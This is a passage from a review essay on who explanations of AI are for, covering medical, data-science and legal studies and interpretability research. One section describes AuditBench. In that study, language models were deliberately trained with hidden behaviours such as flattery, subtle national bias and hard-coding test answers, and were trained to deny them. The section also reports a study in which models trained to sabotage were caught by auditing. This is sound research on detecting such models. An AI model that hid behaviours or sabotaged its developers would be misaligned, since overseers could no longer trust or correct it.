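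The likely reason is that the annotation gave each group a different amount of new information. An emergency doctor may overlook a shadow on a lung despite understanding what it means, whereas a radiologist has usually seen it already. In Guo, Ustun and Hullman's terms, the annotation helps someone who reads the image imperfectly, and the better they read it, the less there is to correct. On the hardest X-rays, the annotation seemed to help even the radiologists.

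There are reasons not to generalise too far from this. The analysis covers only six cases, and most doctors did well on them, so the radiologists had little room to improve. Xu and colleagues' physicians had the opposite problem, with little room to get worse. The main regression also did not test whether the annotations' effect differed between the groups, and a significant effect in only one group does not by itself prove a difference. By its estimates, annotations more than doubled the odds of a correct diagnosis when the advice carried a human label, but raised them only by about a third when it carried an AI label. The difference between the labels was not significant, but it is a reason for caution about applying the result to AI.

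Most importantly, all the advice was correct, so the experiment cannot show who would notice a bad explanation. Non-radiologists who benefited from annotations in the right place might have been just as willing to follow annotations in the wrong place.

### Specialists can gain from explanations

Explanations can help specialists, even though radiologists were indifferent to annotations. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, an eye-tracking study, compared the same 76 dermatologists with the AI's predictions alone and with predictions plus explanations. Adding explanations raised their balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of melanomas and harmless lesions they got right, from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013).

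This gain over an AI-only control conflicts with the idea that doctors do best with a bare prediction, and unlike the order found for physicians in Xu and colleagues' experiment, it is statistically significant. However, the effect varied considerably between individuals. With explanations, 34 of the dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. Domain expertise alone evidently doesn't determine how a person responds to an explanation, since they were all dermatologists.

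### Specialists misled by citations

If specialists can learn from an explanation, a bad one may also mislead them. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this on 46 physicians working in dermatology, 20 of whom had at least ten years of experience since completing their training. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each answer, they saw the answer from CORA, an LLM-based system, and the passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook. They then judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could keep or change their own.

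With CORA's help, the physicians' average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the physicians, 37 improved and only one got worse. But they had started with far more right answers than Xu and colleagues' physicians, so they had more right answers to abandon when the AI was wrong. On 48 occasions a physician was initially right and CORA was wrong, and on 17 of these (35%) the physician gave up the right answer.

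The specialists abandoned a third of the right answers that the AI contradicted, which makes it hard to argue that specialists are generally immune to an AI's mistakes. Their loss is similar to the 30% or so that the public lost with LLM explanations in Xu and colleagues' experiment, where people also started out right about 70% of the time. The tasks were too different for a close comparison, since one used exam-style questions and the other photographs.

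Chanda and colleagues also report both of the cases needed to tell checking from conviction.

| | No citation seemed to support CORA | At least one citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

These physicians changed their minds far more often when they thought the evidence supported CORA's answer, which is consistent with checking the evidence rather than following CORA blindly or merely being stubborn. Their judgement of the evidence was informative, because CORA was right on 93% of the questions for which most physicians who rated the citations found at least one supportive, and on 66% of the others.

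The check failed when a passage appeared to support a wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues think this happens because a passage can concern the right disease or drug without containing the fact needed to settle the question. Experts know enough to see that such a passage is relevant, and may mistake its relevance for proof. A lay person could make the same mistake, but the result shows that training in the subject is not enough to prevent it.

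The bottom row of the table is based on only 48 decisions, and the 95% interval for the 35% runs from 17% to 53%. The physicians also rated the citations after they had seen CORA's answer. Those who were already starting to agree with it may have rated the passages higher as a result, in which case the favourable rating was partly an effect of persuasion, not its cause. And because everyone saw citations, there is no way to know whether an answer without them would have misled fewer people. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment to settle this, in which right and wrong answers each come with passages that support them, contradict them or merely share their topic, or with no passages at all.

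### What experts check

Even a careful expert can only check an explanation against what they know. A dermatologist knows what a melanoma looks like but usually not what a classifier computed. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023), Han and colleagues examined whether this affects which explanations people trust. They compared doctors with computer science students, who stood in for lay people, and varied the explanations' faithfulness and their alignment, which is how well they agree with existing medical knowledge.

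The students' trust in the model correlated with faithfulness, while the doctors' trust correlated with alignment. Han and colleagues suggest that the doctors' knowledge biased them, so that they focused on whether an explanation agreed with their existing beliefs before they had established that it described the model. The students had no such beliefs and could judge only faithfulness.

If a classifier responds to surgical ink, a faithful heat map will highlight the ink, and a dermatologist will rightly become suspicious. An unfaithful heat map might instead highlight the mole's irregular border. Because that fits what the dermatologist knows about melanoma, the dermatologist may trust the classifier. Medical knowledge therefore helps doctors catch medically implausible explanations, but offers little protection from plausible ones that are untrue of the model. GPT-4V's explanations in Xu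 and colleagues' experiment carried this risk, since GPT-4V could draw on the criteria for melanoma but had no information about how the classifier had reached its diagnosis.

The "lay people" in this study were computer science students, who probably know more about models than most patients do. Their attention to faithfulness may reflect that knowledge as well as their ignorance of medicine. The study also measured trust, which is a poor guide to how well people decide. It gives a reason why experts' resistance could be selective, but doesn't show how many mistakes this selectivity causes.

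### The scope of "experts are resilient"

The best evidence that experts resist an AI's mistakes comes from generalist doctors who had already made their own diagnosis, on a task so difficult that few of those diagnoses were right and the AI had few correct ones to overturn. Medical students relied more on the AI, so training probably had some effect even there. The claim does not extend to all specialists, because the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study accepted wrong answers that seemed well supported, even though they too had decided first.

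It also doesn't show whether experts make good use of an AI that is right. When the AI's diagnosis was correct, family doctors usually did not rank it first. They were resilient in a sense, but that would not have helped a patient with Lyme disease. A hospital that wants doctors to rely on AI appropriately should look for studies that report both how often doctors accept right advice and how often they reject wrong advice, and be wary of any study that reports only one.

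"Expert" should mean someone with knowledge relevant to the particular claim an explanation makes. A family doctor may know enough to reject a rationale that misdescribes a common rash, but not one that misdescribes a rare skin lymphoma. A dermatologist could judge both and still be unable to tell whether either rationale accurately describes how the classifier works. A short test before the experiment would measure relevant knowledge better than job title or years in practice, which are rough proxies.

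A fair test would give experts and novices the same cases, chosen so that each group gets a substantial share right unaided, but not nearly all. The researchers would assign explanations at random, show some participants only the AI's prediction, and make the AI wrong often enough to count how often people adopt its errors. None of the studies here meets all these conditions. Until one does, a hospital has good reason not to assume either way whether an explanation that misled the public will also mislead its doctors.

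## How knowledge of AI and a person's role change what an explanation must do

Domain expertise, AI expertise and role can vary separately, so experiments that vary only domain expertise provide little evidence about the effects of AI expertise or role. For example, an engineer who builds skin-lesion classifiers and finds a strange mole on her own arm has a lot of AI expertise and little domain expertise, and in the clinic she is a patient. A person's role is the position from which they deal with the AI's output, and it determines what they can do with an explanation. At work, as a developer, the engineer can change the model. Her doctor, as its operator, can follow or overrule it. As a patient, the engineer can only accept the resulting decision or object to it.

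### AI students and a column of numbers

In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021) compared 96 students on a university AI course with 83 crowd workers who knew nothing about AI or programming. Participants imagined being stranded on another planet and watched three robots cross a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots moved identically and differed only in how they explained their moves. One gave reasons in ordinary language, such as having to wait for a gap between the boulders. Another only announced its action ("I will stand still"). The third showed five unlabelled numbers.

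The numbers were Q-values, the learning algorithm's estimates of how good each possible action was. The robots always took the action with the highest value, so these numbers determined what they did. The reasons came from a separate language model, which imitated what a person might say. Nobody told the participants what the numbers were or which action each one belonged to, so even the students, who had recently taken exams on this kind of algorithm, could learn little from them.

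Both groups ranked the numbers as the hardest explanation to understand. Yet the students ranked the robot with the numbers as more intelligent than the one that announced its actions, and had about equal confidence in the two. The crowd workers had less confidence in the numbers than in the announcements, and did not favour any robot when ranking intelligence.

Some people in both groups trusted the numbers without understanding them, as comments quoted in Lahaye's (2024) *Explainable AI* lecture slides illustrate. One crowd worker wrote of NR, the robot with the numbers, "Because I could not understand [NR's] output, I deemed it to be intelligent". One student did not understand the robot's method either, but was reassured to see that it was calculating something. Another student thought the numbers would be useful if the robot failed, although without labels they could hardly have shown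 what went wrong.

VentureBeat's *Even experts are too quick to rely on AI explanations, study finds* (2021) overstates the study's result. The "experts" were undergraduates, and the participants did not rely on the robots, because they only watched videos and ranked what they saw. The experiment does show that some training in AI can make people read more into technical output than it contains.

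### Data scientists and their own tools

Working data scientists are a better test of AI expertise, because checking models is part of their job. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 of them a model that predicted from US census records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers had planted several faults in the data. For example, they changed the ages of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average age, which made the model's predictions jump at that age. Some participants used SHAP, and the others used a generalised additive model, which people can read directly because it adds up a separate curve for each feature.

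The researchers' questions covered six common problems, and participants noticed about two and a half of them on average. Only four people were suspicious about the ages. Participants still rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw the jump at 38 and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". The chart correctly showed that the model treated an age of 38 as a sign of high income, but the participant mistakenly took this as evidence that the model was sensible.

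A survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience then tested whether the content of the charts mattered. About half of them saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared the most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less willing to deploy it. Across both groups, about two thirds of participants rated the model's readiness highly. Only 5.6% could accurately describe what the scores meant in a chart explaining a single prediction.

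More experienced participants read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and experience had only weak negative correlations with confidence in the explanations (−0.17) and in the model (−0.27). The study also had no group without a tool, so it can't show whether the charts made people better or worse at finding faults. It does show that even people who build models for a living can misread a popular type of explanation.

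### Ten novices and ten experts

In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) added three explanation methods, including a version of SHAP, to DashAI, a free program for training models without programming. Ten machine-learning novices and ten experts used all three. Every participant produced and analysed a ranking of the most important features, and 80% completed the SHAP task. Novices tended to be more satisfied with the explanations, while experts more often found them incomplete or short of detail.

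That pattern is plausible, since experts know what is missing, but a study of 20 people can't establish it. The researchers compared how many novices and experts scored above and below the median for satisfaction, which gave a p-value of 0.082. That would be the result if seven novices and three experts had scored above the median. With one fewer novice and one more expert above it, the p-value would have been about 0.37. A study with ten people in each group is likely to detect a difference only if it is very large, around 1.3 standard deviations.

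The success rates are uncertain too, since 16 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 56% to 94%. A study of this size can show whether people get stuck in the software, which was one of its aims. Abarca and colleagues also conclude that explanations improved confidence and made the system seem more predictable, but everyone saw explanations, so there was nothing to compare these ratings with. The trust questionnaire was also unreliable by the researchers' own test.

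### What affected people ask

None of these participants were affected by the decisions of the machine they were judging. In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people in Austria who knew little about AI and might be affected by it or work with it. Half considered the AMS algorithm, which a company had developed for Austria's public employment agency. The algorithm estimated a job-seeker's chance of finding work from details such as age, education and nationality, and counsellors would have used the estimate when deciding what support to offer. The project stopped in 2021 after privacy objections, before the agency had put the algorithm into use. The other half considered a wristband that detects falls and monitors older people at home.

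The participants could question the interviewer for half an hour before they had to vote on whether to adopt the system. Halfway through this session, they received a list of typical questions that other researchers had compiled from AI developers and designers.

| Subject | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| How the system works, including its features, output and errors | 187 |
| How people and organisations would use it | 89 |
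| Why and how an institution would introduce it | 69 |
| The data | 43 |

Questions about how the system works were the most common in these totals, but many of them, and most of those about data, came up only after participants had seen the list. The totals therefore partly reflect what developers find interesting. Before seeing the list, participants asked more about use and context: what the agency hoped to gain, whether counsellors would still talk to people properly, and what someone could do about a mistake. One job-seeker wanted to see the results of any analysis and asked whether there was a right of appeal.

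People considering the AMS algorithm asked 28 questions about its features, such as which personal details it used and how much each one counted. They asked most of these technical questions before they saw the list, so the list alone does not explain them. A feature score could answer some of them, but none of the standard explanation methods addresses the question of why the agency wanted to score people at all.

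The task also affected what people asked. Someone voting on a policy has reason to ask about its aims, while someone who has just lost a training place might care more about their own score. Only six questions were about how the system would handle a particular case, so the table is not a reliable list of what a rejected applicant needs to know.

Answers to their own questions made nine participants more confident in their vote, but only four said they understood the system better, and six said they understood it less well. Some of the six may have realised how much they did not know, so a drop in self-rated understanding does not necessarily mean that the explanations failed.

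### When affected people have to use the answers

In *Better Together?* (2024), the same team, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, turned such questions into 36 printed cards about the AMS algorithm, each with a short answer. They gave the cards to 43 AI novices, 12 working alone and 31 in eight groups. Everyone then answered four multiple-choice questions about whether Harald, a fictional job-seeker, could change his data, how the system would rate his chances, what support he would get and whether he could appeal.

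People working alone got an average of about 3.2 questions right, against 2.2 for people in groups. Group members could share out the reading and explain things to each other, but no group calculated Harald's exact score, while several individuals did. The comparison is not entirely fair to the groups, because 11 of the 12 individuals had been to university, compared with about half of the group members, and the individuals had more time for the questions.

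The most worrying result concerns the eight people in the two groups of job-seekers, whose situation was closest to Harald's. They averaged 1.5 correct answers, while random guessing would give about 1.7, since two of the questions had two options and two had three. One participant in these groups said the cards were like letters from a court, adding, "I understand every single word, but I don't understand the context." Another gave up on a question, saying they were too stupid for it. Eight people are too few for a general conclusion about job-seekers, and the one job-seeker who worked alone got three answers right. Still, an average over all 43 novices would have hidden the groups' low scores.

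Ratings of understanding would not have shown it either. One job-seeker's rating rose from 1 to 4 out of 5 over the session, but they got only two of the four answers right.

The cards worked better for debating whether the agency should use the system. In a group of staff and volunteers from a civil society organisation, one participant noticed that the algorithm favoured men and counted caring duties only against women. The three members who voted on the basis of such arguments did not need to understand the arithmetic to see the problem. The group rejected the system, although three of its four members had initially supported it.

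### Operators and developers

People who work with AI also want to know more than how a prediction came about, but they are better able to find out. For *Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 professionals with experience of building, buying or using AI, and turned their answers into a "Stakeholder Playbook" that lists what people in nine kinds of role want explained. The roles include developers, trainers, lawyers and end-users, but not people affected by decisions.

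| | Affected person | Operator | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to know | What the system is for, which personal details count, how to correct a mistake | What data go in, how the system processes them, how to deal with faults | How the output changes across realistic cases, whether more data would be worth having |
| Can turn to | Family, staff of the institution | The system's developers | People who know the work the system is for |
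| Can do | Ask, correct, appeal | Follow or overrule the output | Change the system |
| Main source | Schmude and colleagues | Hoffman and colleagues | Hoffman and colleagues |

The second row may matter as much as the first. Hoffman and colleagues found that professionals often learned how a system worked by trying it out or talking to its engineers, so the Playbook lists the people each role needs access to. Job-seekers also looked for someone to trust but had fewer people to choose from, and one asked the interviewer how to vote. An explanation for affected people therefore has to cover more by itself or come with a person who can answer questions.

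Several professionals said they did not need to know how their AI worked, and only about half always wanted explanations or wanted better ones. That is a reason not to force explanations on every operator, but it does not apply to someone whose benefits depend on the result and who can't try the system a few times before relying on it. The Playbook records what 18 people with postgraduate degrees said they wanted, and the study did not test whether getting it improves their work.

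### The objection that roles are too crude

The best evidence against Hoffman and colleagues' role categories comes from their own study. All but two participants had experience of more than one role, and people in different roles often wanted the same things. For example, lawyers and procurement staff both wanted to know about a system's biases and assumptions. If a developer may also be a trainer and an occasional user, giving each role a separate explanation could be wasteful and mistaken.

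The objection applies strongly to schemes that treat a role as a type of person. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) divides users into data scientists, data analysts and domain experts, and describes the domain experts as having a limited technical background. These groups, like those of Mohseni and colleagues, leave some people without a clear place, such as a radiologist who also trains models.

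It is much weaker if a role belongs to the task at hand. A job counsellor who becomes unemployed knows as much about the labour market as before, but she can no longer overrule the score. She needs something different from an explanation because her options have changed. In an experiment, researchers can assign the role through the task and measure domain and AI expertise separately with short tests. They can then find out whether two roles need different explanations. The overlaps in the Playbook suggest that sometimes they do not.

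### Who is owed an explanation under EU law

Sometimes the law specifies who an explanation is for and what it must do. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled on 27 February 2025 that the GDPR entitles such a person to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce the result from their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so handing over the algorithm or describing every step in detail is not enough.

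The Court tied this right to people's ability to check their data and contest the decision, so the complete description that an auditor might want can fail the legal test for a customer. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer to what extent different data would have changed the result, which is a kind of counterfactual. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's.

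The EU's AI Act adds two duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires providers to make such a system transparent enough for the organisations that deploy it to interpret its output and use it properly. Article 86 gives people the right to ask the deploying organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies when a decision based on such a system has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

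| Rule | Audience | Purpose | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as interpreted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | People subject to a fully automated decision with significant effects | Checking data and contesting the decision | Already applies |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Organisations that deploy a high-risk system | Interpreting and using its output | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring; 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices |
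| AI Act, Article 86 | People adversely affected by a decision based on a listed high-risk system | Exercising their rights | Probably 2 December 2027 in practice |

The later dates come from the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review. The start date of Article 86 is less clear than that of Article 13. Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but it covers only systems that count as high-risk. If the rules for classifying systems do not apply until December 2027, a deploying organisation can argue that the right in Article 86 covers no systems before then.

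The rules also differ in scope. Article 86 can cover a decision made by a person who used an AI's output, as a counsellor would have done with the AMS algorithm, while the GDPR right applies only if the decision is automated. But Article 86 covers only the sensitive uses listed in the Act, so it would not normally help a patient whose doctor had used a mole classifier, which is regulated as a medical device. None of the three rules sets a test of whether the audience has understood. A provider could satisfy a bank's engineers under Article 13 and still leave the bank without an explanation that an applicant could understand.

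### Evidence that someone could contest a decision

A direct test would recruit people like those the system affects, including people with little formal education, and give each a realistic decision. Some decisions would be sound and others would contain an error, such as a wrong income or a feature the law forbids. A control group would see only the decision and the instructions for appealing. The researchers would record whether people spotted the error, found the right procedure and gave a reason an independent reviewer would accept.

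The researchers should report appeals against wrong decisions and appeals against sound ones separately, rather than only the total. Suppose 100 people receive a wrong decision and another 100 a sound one. With one letter, 60 of the first group and 50 of the second appeal. With another letter, 55 and 15 do. The first letter produces 40 more appeals, but 35 of those are against sound decisions. A charity that cares most about missed errors might still prefer the first letter, because five more people with wrong decisions appeal.

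The type of error also affects what an explanation must include. If a bank has recorded an applicant's monthly income as €1,200 when it is really €2,100, the applicant may not notice the mistake when told "you would have been approved with €300 more", but would see it at once when told the recorded income. Neither explanation would show a woman that the model counts caring duties against women but not men. To contest a rule as well as an entry on a form, people need information about how the system treats others.

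The questions about Harald come closest to such a test in these studies, but participants only had to say whether he could appeal, not write an appeal. Studies of clinicians or developers can't fill this gap, because success in either group would not show that an applicant could use the same explanation. A doctor compares the AI's answer with medical knowledge and has the authority to reject it, and a developer can look inside the model and repair it. An applicant knows their own circumstances, has a personal stake in the outcome and must persuade somebody else.

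Failure may carry over from experts to lay people more easily than success does. If very few data scientists can say what the scores on a SHAP chart mean, a bank has little reason to expect its customers to understand the same chart. A plainer version might still work, but only a test with customers could show that.

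## Developers, auditors and language models as the audience

Unlike a loan applicant, the people who build or inspect a large language model can look inside it. Interpretability tools for doing this include the sparse autoencoder described earlier, which breaks a network's internal activity into features, and methods that trace an answer to the training examples that influenced it most. Purpose and audience matter here as much as they do in a clinic. A developer who knows that a model invents citations wants to know what to change. A safety auditor doesn't know what, if anything, is wrong with the model and needs clues about where to look. The auditor may also be an AI agent, a language model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps.

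### Judging a method by the actions it enables

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should judge interpretability work partly by what it lets people do. They call work actionable if its findings guide decisions that people would not otherwise have made and that serve a goal outside interpretability, such as a safer or more accurate model.

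They rate such work on two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the researchers spell out the action. A remark that the findings might help safety research scores low, while an instruction to delete 300 listed training examples and retrain the model scores high. Validation is the strength of the evidence that the action helps. The instruction would score low on validation until someone followed it and measured the result.

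Their six-item checklist for researchers starts with the purpose and the audience. Researchers should name the specific problem they eventually hope to solve and say who would act on the findings. The audience matters because a developer choosing training data needs an analysis of individual examples, while a clinician needs reasons in medical terms and an auditor checking compliance needs a summary of the whole system. Under the other items, researchers should propose concrete actions, try them out where possible, use realistic models and data, and measure practical success.

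Orgad and colleagues also object to comparing interpretability methods only with one another. A developer who wants a model to refuse dangerous requests can rewrite its instructions or train it further, so an interpretability method is worth using only if it works better. They cite AxBench, a benchmark on which these simpler approaches often controlled language models better than interpretability methods did. Including the simpler approaches in a comparison serves the same function as an AI-only control in a study of decisions.

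In their criteria, Orgad and colleagues pay less attention to whether the intended audience can carry out the action. They want tests with human users when an explanation is meant to help people use a model's output, but when the action is a change to the model, their tests mostly concern the change itself. In the checklist, they ask researchers to make that change themselves. Such a test can show that a method works for its inventors, but not that a developer at another company could get the same result.

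### The defence of exploratory research

Some researchers doubt that this is the right standard. Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, used the history of Venetian glassmaking to answer a call for more practical interpretability research. As Orgad and colleagues summarise the argument, nobody can yet predict which techniques will be useful, so researchers should be free to follow their curiosity.

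Orgad and colleagues' own examples provide some good evidence for this view. In 2021, Geva and colleagues suggested that certain layers of a language model work like a memory that matches patterns and returns stored information. They recommended no specific action, so their paper would have scored low on both dimensions. Other researchers later built on the idea to develop methods for editing what a model has learned. A reviewer who judged the paper only by the actions it enabled in 2021 would have undervalued it.

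Such examples show that exploration can pay off, but not how often, because people remember the successes. Bau was responding to Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind. The company's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how its team moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole models and began to measure its progress on proxy tasks. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda argues that objective tasks help in pure science too, because researchers fool themselves easily and such tasks help them check that a finding is true as well as useful.

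Orgad and colleagues call exploratory work necessary and do not ask every project to produce something practical. So the two sides disagree mostly about how much credit a paper should get before anyone has found a use for it.

### An AI agent as the auditor

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested interpretability tools by giving them to an auditor with a job to do. They trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring one country's interests. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. Each behaviour had four versions, one for each combination of two ways of implanting it and two ways of discouraging confessions.

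The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. In the control condition, it could only chat with the model it was investigating. In each of the other 12 conditions, it also had one extra tool. After a fixed amount of work, the agent had to submit ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. The audit succeeded if another language model judged that any of them matched. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits of each model in each condition.

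| Extra tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Three unusual ways of prompting the model, with the agent writing the prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| The same three, with a second language model writing many varied prompts | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| A tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The agent gained nothing from the three prompting techniques when it had to operate them itself, but gained a lot when another model operated them. The techniques were the same in both cases, so the difference came from how well each version of the tool suited its user.

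The five tools that use the model's internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on the models trained more effectively against confessing. A developer who had tested such a tool only on the easy models would have expected it to help with the hard ones.

While developing the tools, Sheshadri and colleagues also tested them without the agent. They ran each tool on a fixed set of inputs and asked a language model whether the results contained strong evidence of the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the audits, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. They suggest three causes:

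- The agent neglected useful tools. It never used one of the prompting techniques in two thirds of the audits that offered it.
- Some tools distracted the agent. Under the honesty tool, models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.
- The agent had relevant evidence but did not draw the right conclusion. One model cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected answers. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of programming competitions, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code.

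The design of the test without the agent probably explains part of the gap. The language model that judged the evidence already knew the hidden behaviour, and clues are much easier to recognise when you know the answer. A real auditor has to work out what to suspect from a very large number of possibilities. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that testing such tools in isolation can be misleading about how useful they are. Guo, Ustun and Hullman found a similar gap when their AI auditor used little of the information in its explanations.

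These results apply only to one small model acting as the auditor. Stronger agents might neglect fewer tools and need less help with prompts, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the difference between versions of a tool may shrink. Human auditors might have different difficulties. In an earlier exercise by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective. But a team can't repeat an audit once it knows the answer, which is one reason to use agents.

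The scoring also suits only one part of an auditor's purpose. All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, and the agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty if the tenth was right. A company deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how often an audit raises a false alarm. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, included harmless models for comparison. A person working with an auditing agent identified the three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and accused neither of the two harmless ones. But the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing, and five models are too few to estimate the false alarm rate.

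### Language models in place of human participants

The agent in *AuditBench* was a real user, because companies use AI agents to audit models. If it ignores a good tool, that is a finding about the audience. A language model can also stand in for a human participant, such as a nurse reading an explanation. The simulation is wrong if the model ignores something that a nurse would have used.

Using language models in place of people is attractive because a researcher could compare ten explanations in an afternoon without recruiting anyone. Kenny and colleagues tested the idea on five published human studies, one for each of the purposes in their framework. They gave adapted versions of the tasks to 14 language models and checked whether each model ranked the explanations as the people had. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1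 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

| Purpose | People in the original study | Explanations or conditions ranked | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Non-experts | 6 | 0.76 |
| Teaching a person | Non-experts | 3 | 0.71 |
| Calibrating reliance | Non-experts | 3 | 0.67 |
| Improving a model | Healthcare staff | 3 | 0.57 |
| Recommending an action | Non-experts | 200 loan plans, ranked by size of change | 0.51 |

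The average over all five was 0.65, and every language model had a positive average. But a language model's score could vary widely by purpose. Claude 4.8 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet reproduced the human order exactly for both teaching and reliance, yet scored −0.5 for improving a model.

### When a stand-in keeps the right order

A stand-in can be wrong about every score and still put the explanations in the right order, and Kenny and colleagues give a condition under which it will. Call the average human scores for two explanations μ₁ and μ₂, and the stand-in's errors on them ε₁ and ε₂. The stand-in is certain to keep the human order if

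|ε₁ − ε₂| < |μ₁ − μ₂|

The stand-in's two errors must differ by less than the two human scores do. The human scores in the first row of this table come from two conditions in Warren and colleagues' teaching study and are 4.6 points apart, while the stand-ins are invented.

| | Errors, in points | Counterfactual | No explanation | Human order kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | | 63.6% | 59.0% | |
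| Stand-in A | +20 and +18 | 83.6% | 77.0% | Yes |
| Stand-in B | +12 and +18 | 75.6% | 77.0% | No |
| Stand-in C | +18 and +12 | 81.6% | 71.0% | Yes |

Stand-in A makes the largest errors but keeps the order because those errors are nearly equal. Stand-in B is closer to the human scores but reverses the order because its errors differ by six points. Stand-in C's errors also differ by six points, but they widen the gap between the human scores, so the order holds. Meeting the condition is therefore enough to keep the order, but a stand-in can also keep it by luck.

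A language model's errors are likely to be larger for some explanations than for others. Kenny and colleagues gave the models feature scores as text, so the models never had to read the kind of chart that data scientists misread in Kaur and colleagues' study. A language model can also work through a long list of numbers that would bore a person. It may therefore overrate dense explanations compared with simple ones, and that kind of error can change a ranking.

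A researcher also can't check the condition without measuring the human gap, which the stand-in was supposed to make unnecessary. Kenny and colleagues did find that the models agreed with people more often when the human gap was larger (a correlation of 0.54 over 26 pairs of conditions, though 14 of the pairs came from the film study). This suggests that stand-ins are more reliable for large differences, such as those between a good explanation and a useless one, than for small ones, which are the hardest to detect with a small human study.

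### What the correlations can show

The correlation of 0.65 is less precise than it looks because three of the five studies ranked only three conditions. Without ties, three conditions can be ranked in six orders, which give only four possible correlations with the human ranking: 1 for the same order, 0.5 for two others, −0.5 for two more and −1 for the reverse. A model ranking at random would get a positive correlation half the time and a perfect one a sixth of the time.

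Across these three studies, the 14 models matched the human order in 18 of 42 attempts, where guessing would give about seven matches. They did better than chance, but they were trained on much of the same text, so their results are not independent. A score of 0.5 means that the model swapped two neighbouring conditions. If those were the top two, the model ranked the wrong explanation first, and a researcher relying on it would have built that one.

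The human rankings are uncertain too, but Kenny and colleagues treat them as fixed. Their human ranking for improving a model comes from *EXMOS* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024). The combined dashboard did significantly better than the one about the data and the one about the model, but those two did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.102). The published figures also leave some doubt about which of the two came second. *EXMOS* reports that 59.25% of the 25 people who used the data dashboard improved the classifier, compared with 40% of the 27 who used the model dashboard. But 59.25% corresponds to 16 out of 27 and 40% to 10 out of 25, so the paper appears to have swapped either the group sizes or the results.

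This uncertainty does not explain why two Claude models scored −0.5. Both rankings that give this score place the combined dashboard second or third, which contradicts the part of the human result that was significant. However, the models' results were unstable. Their 95% intervals run from −1 to about 0.5, and almost half of the record-breaking improvements that Kenny and colleagues examined in this task came from a single additional correct prediction out of 116.

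The score for recommended actions is high if a language model's stated willingness to carry out a plan falls as the plan requires larger changes, whether or not people respond the same way. The original study, Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima's *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, found that the willingness of its 362 participants fell at first as the changes grew, then stayed roughly level. A model whose stated willingness kept falling would score close to 1 without behaving like these people. The low average of 0.51 therefore doesn't show that the models were worst at this purpose. Without this score, the overall average would be about 0.68.

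Kenny and colleagues also left out of the main results a second reliance task, which was to guess people's professions from short biographies. The models did so well without help that explanations had little room to improve their answers. Leaving the task out was sensible, but a similar problem can arise whenever language models stand in for people. An explanation is useful because of what its audience doesn't know or can't do, and a language model may not share those limitations.

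### Repeated answers are not different people

Four of the five human studies used non-experts. The fifth used nurses and other healthcare staff, although its purpose was to improve a model, which is usually a developer's job. The replication therefore provides no evidence that a language model can stand in for a developer, and little evidence that it can stand in for a specialist. The prompts mostly described the audience in a phrase, such as a participant with some technical knowledge of machine learning.

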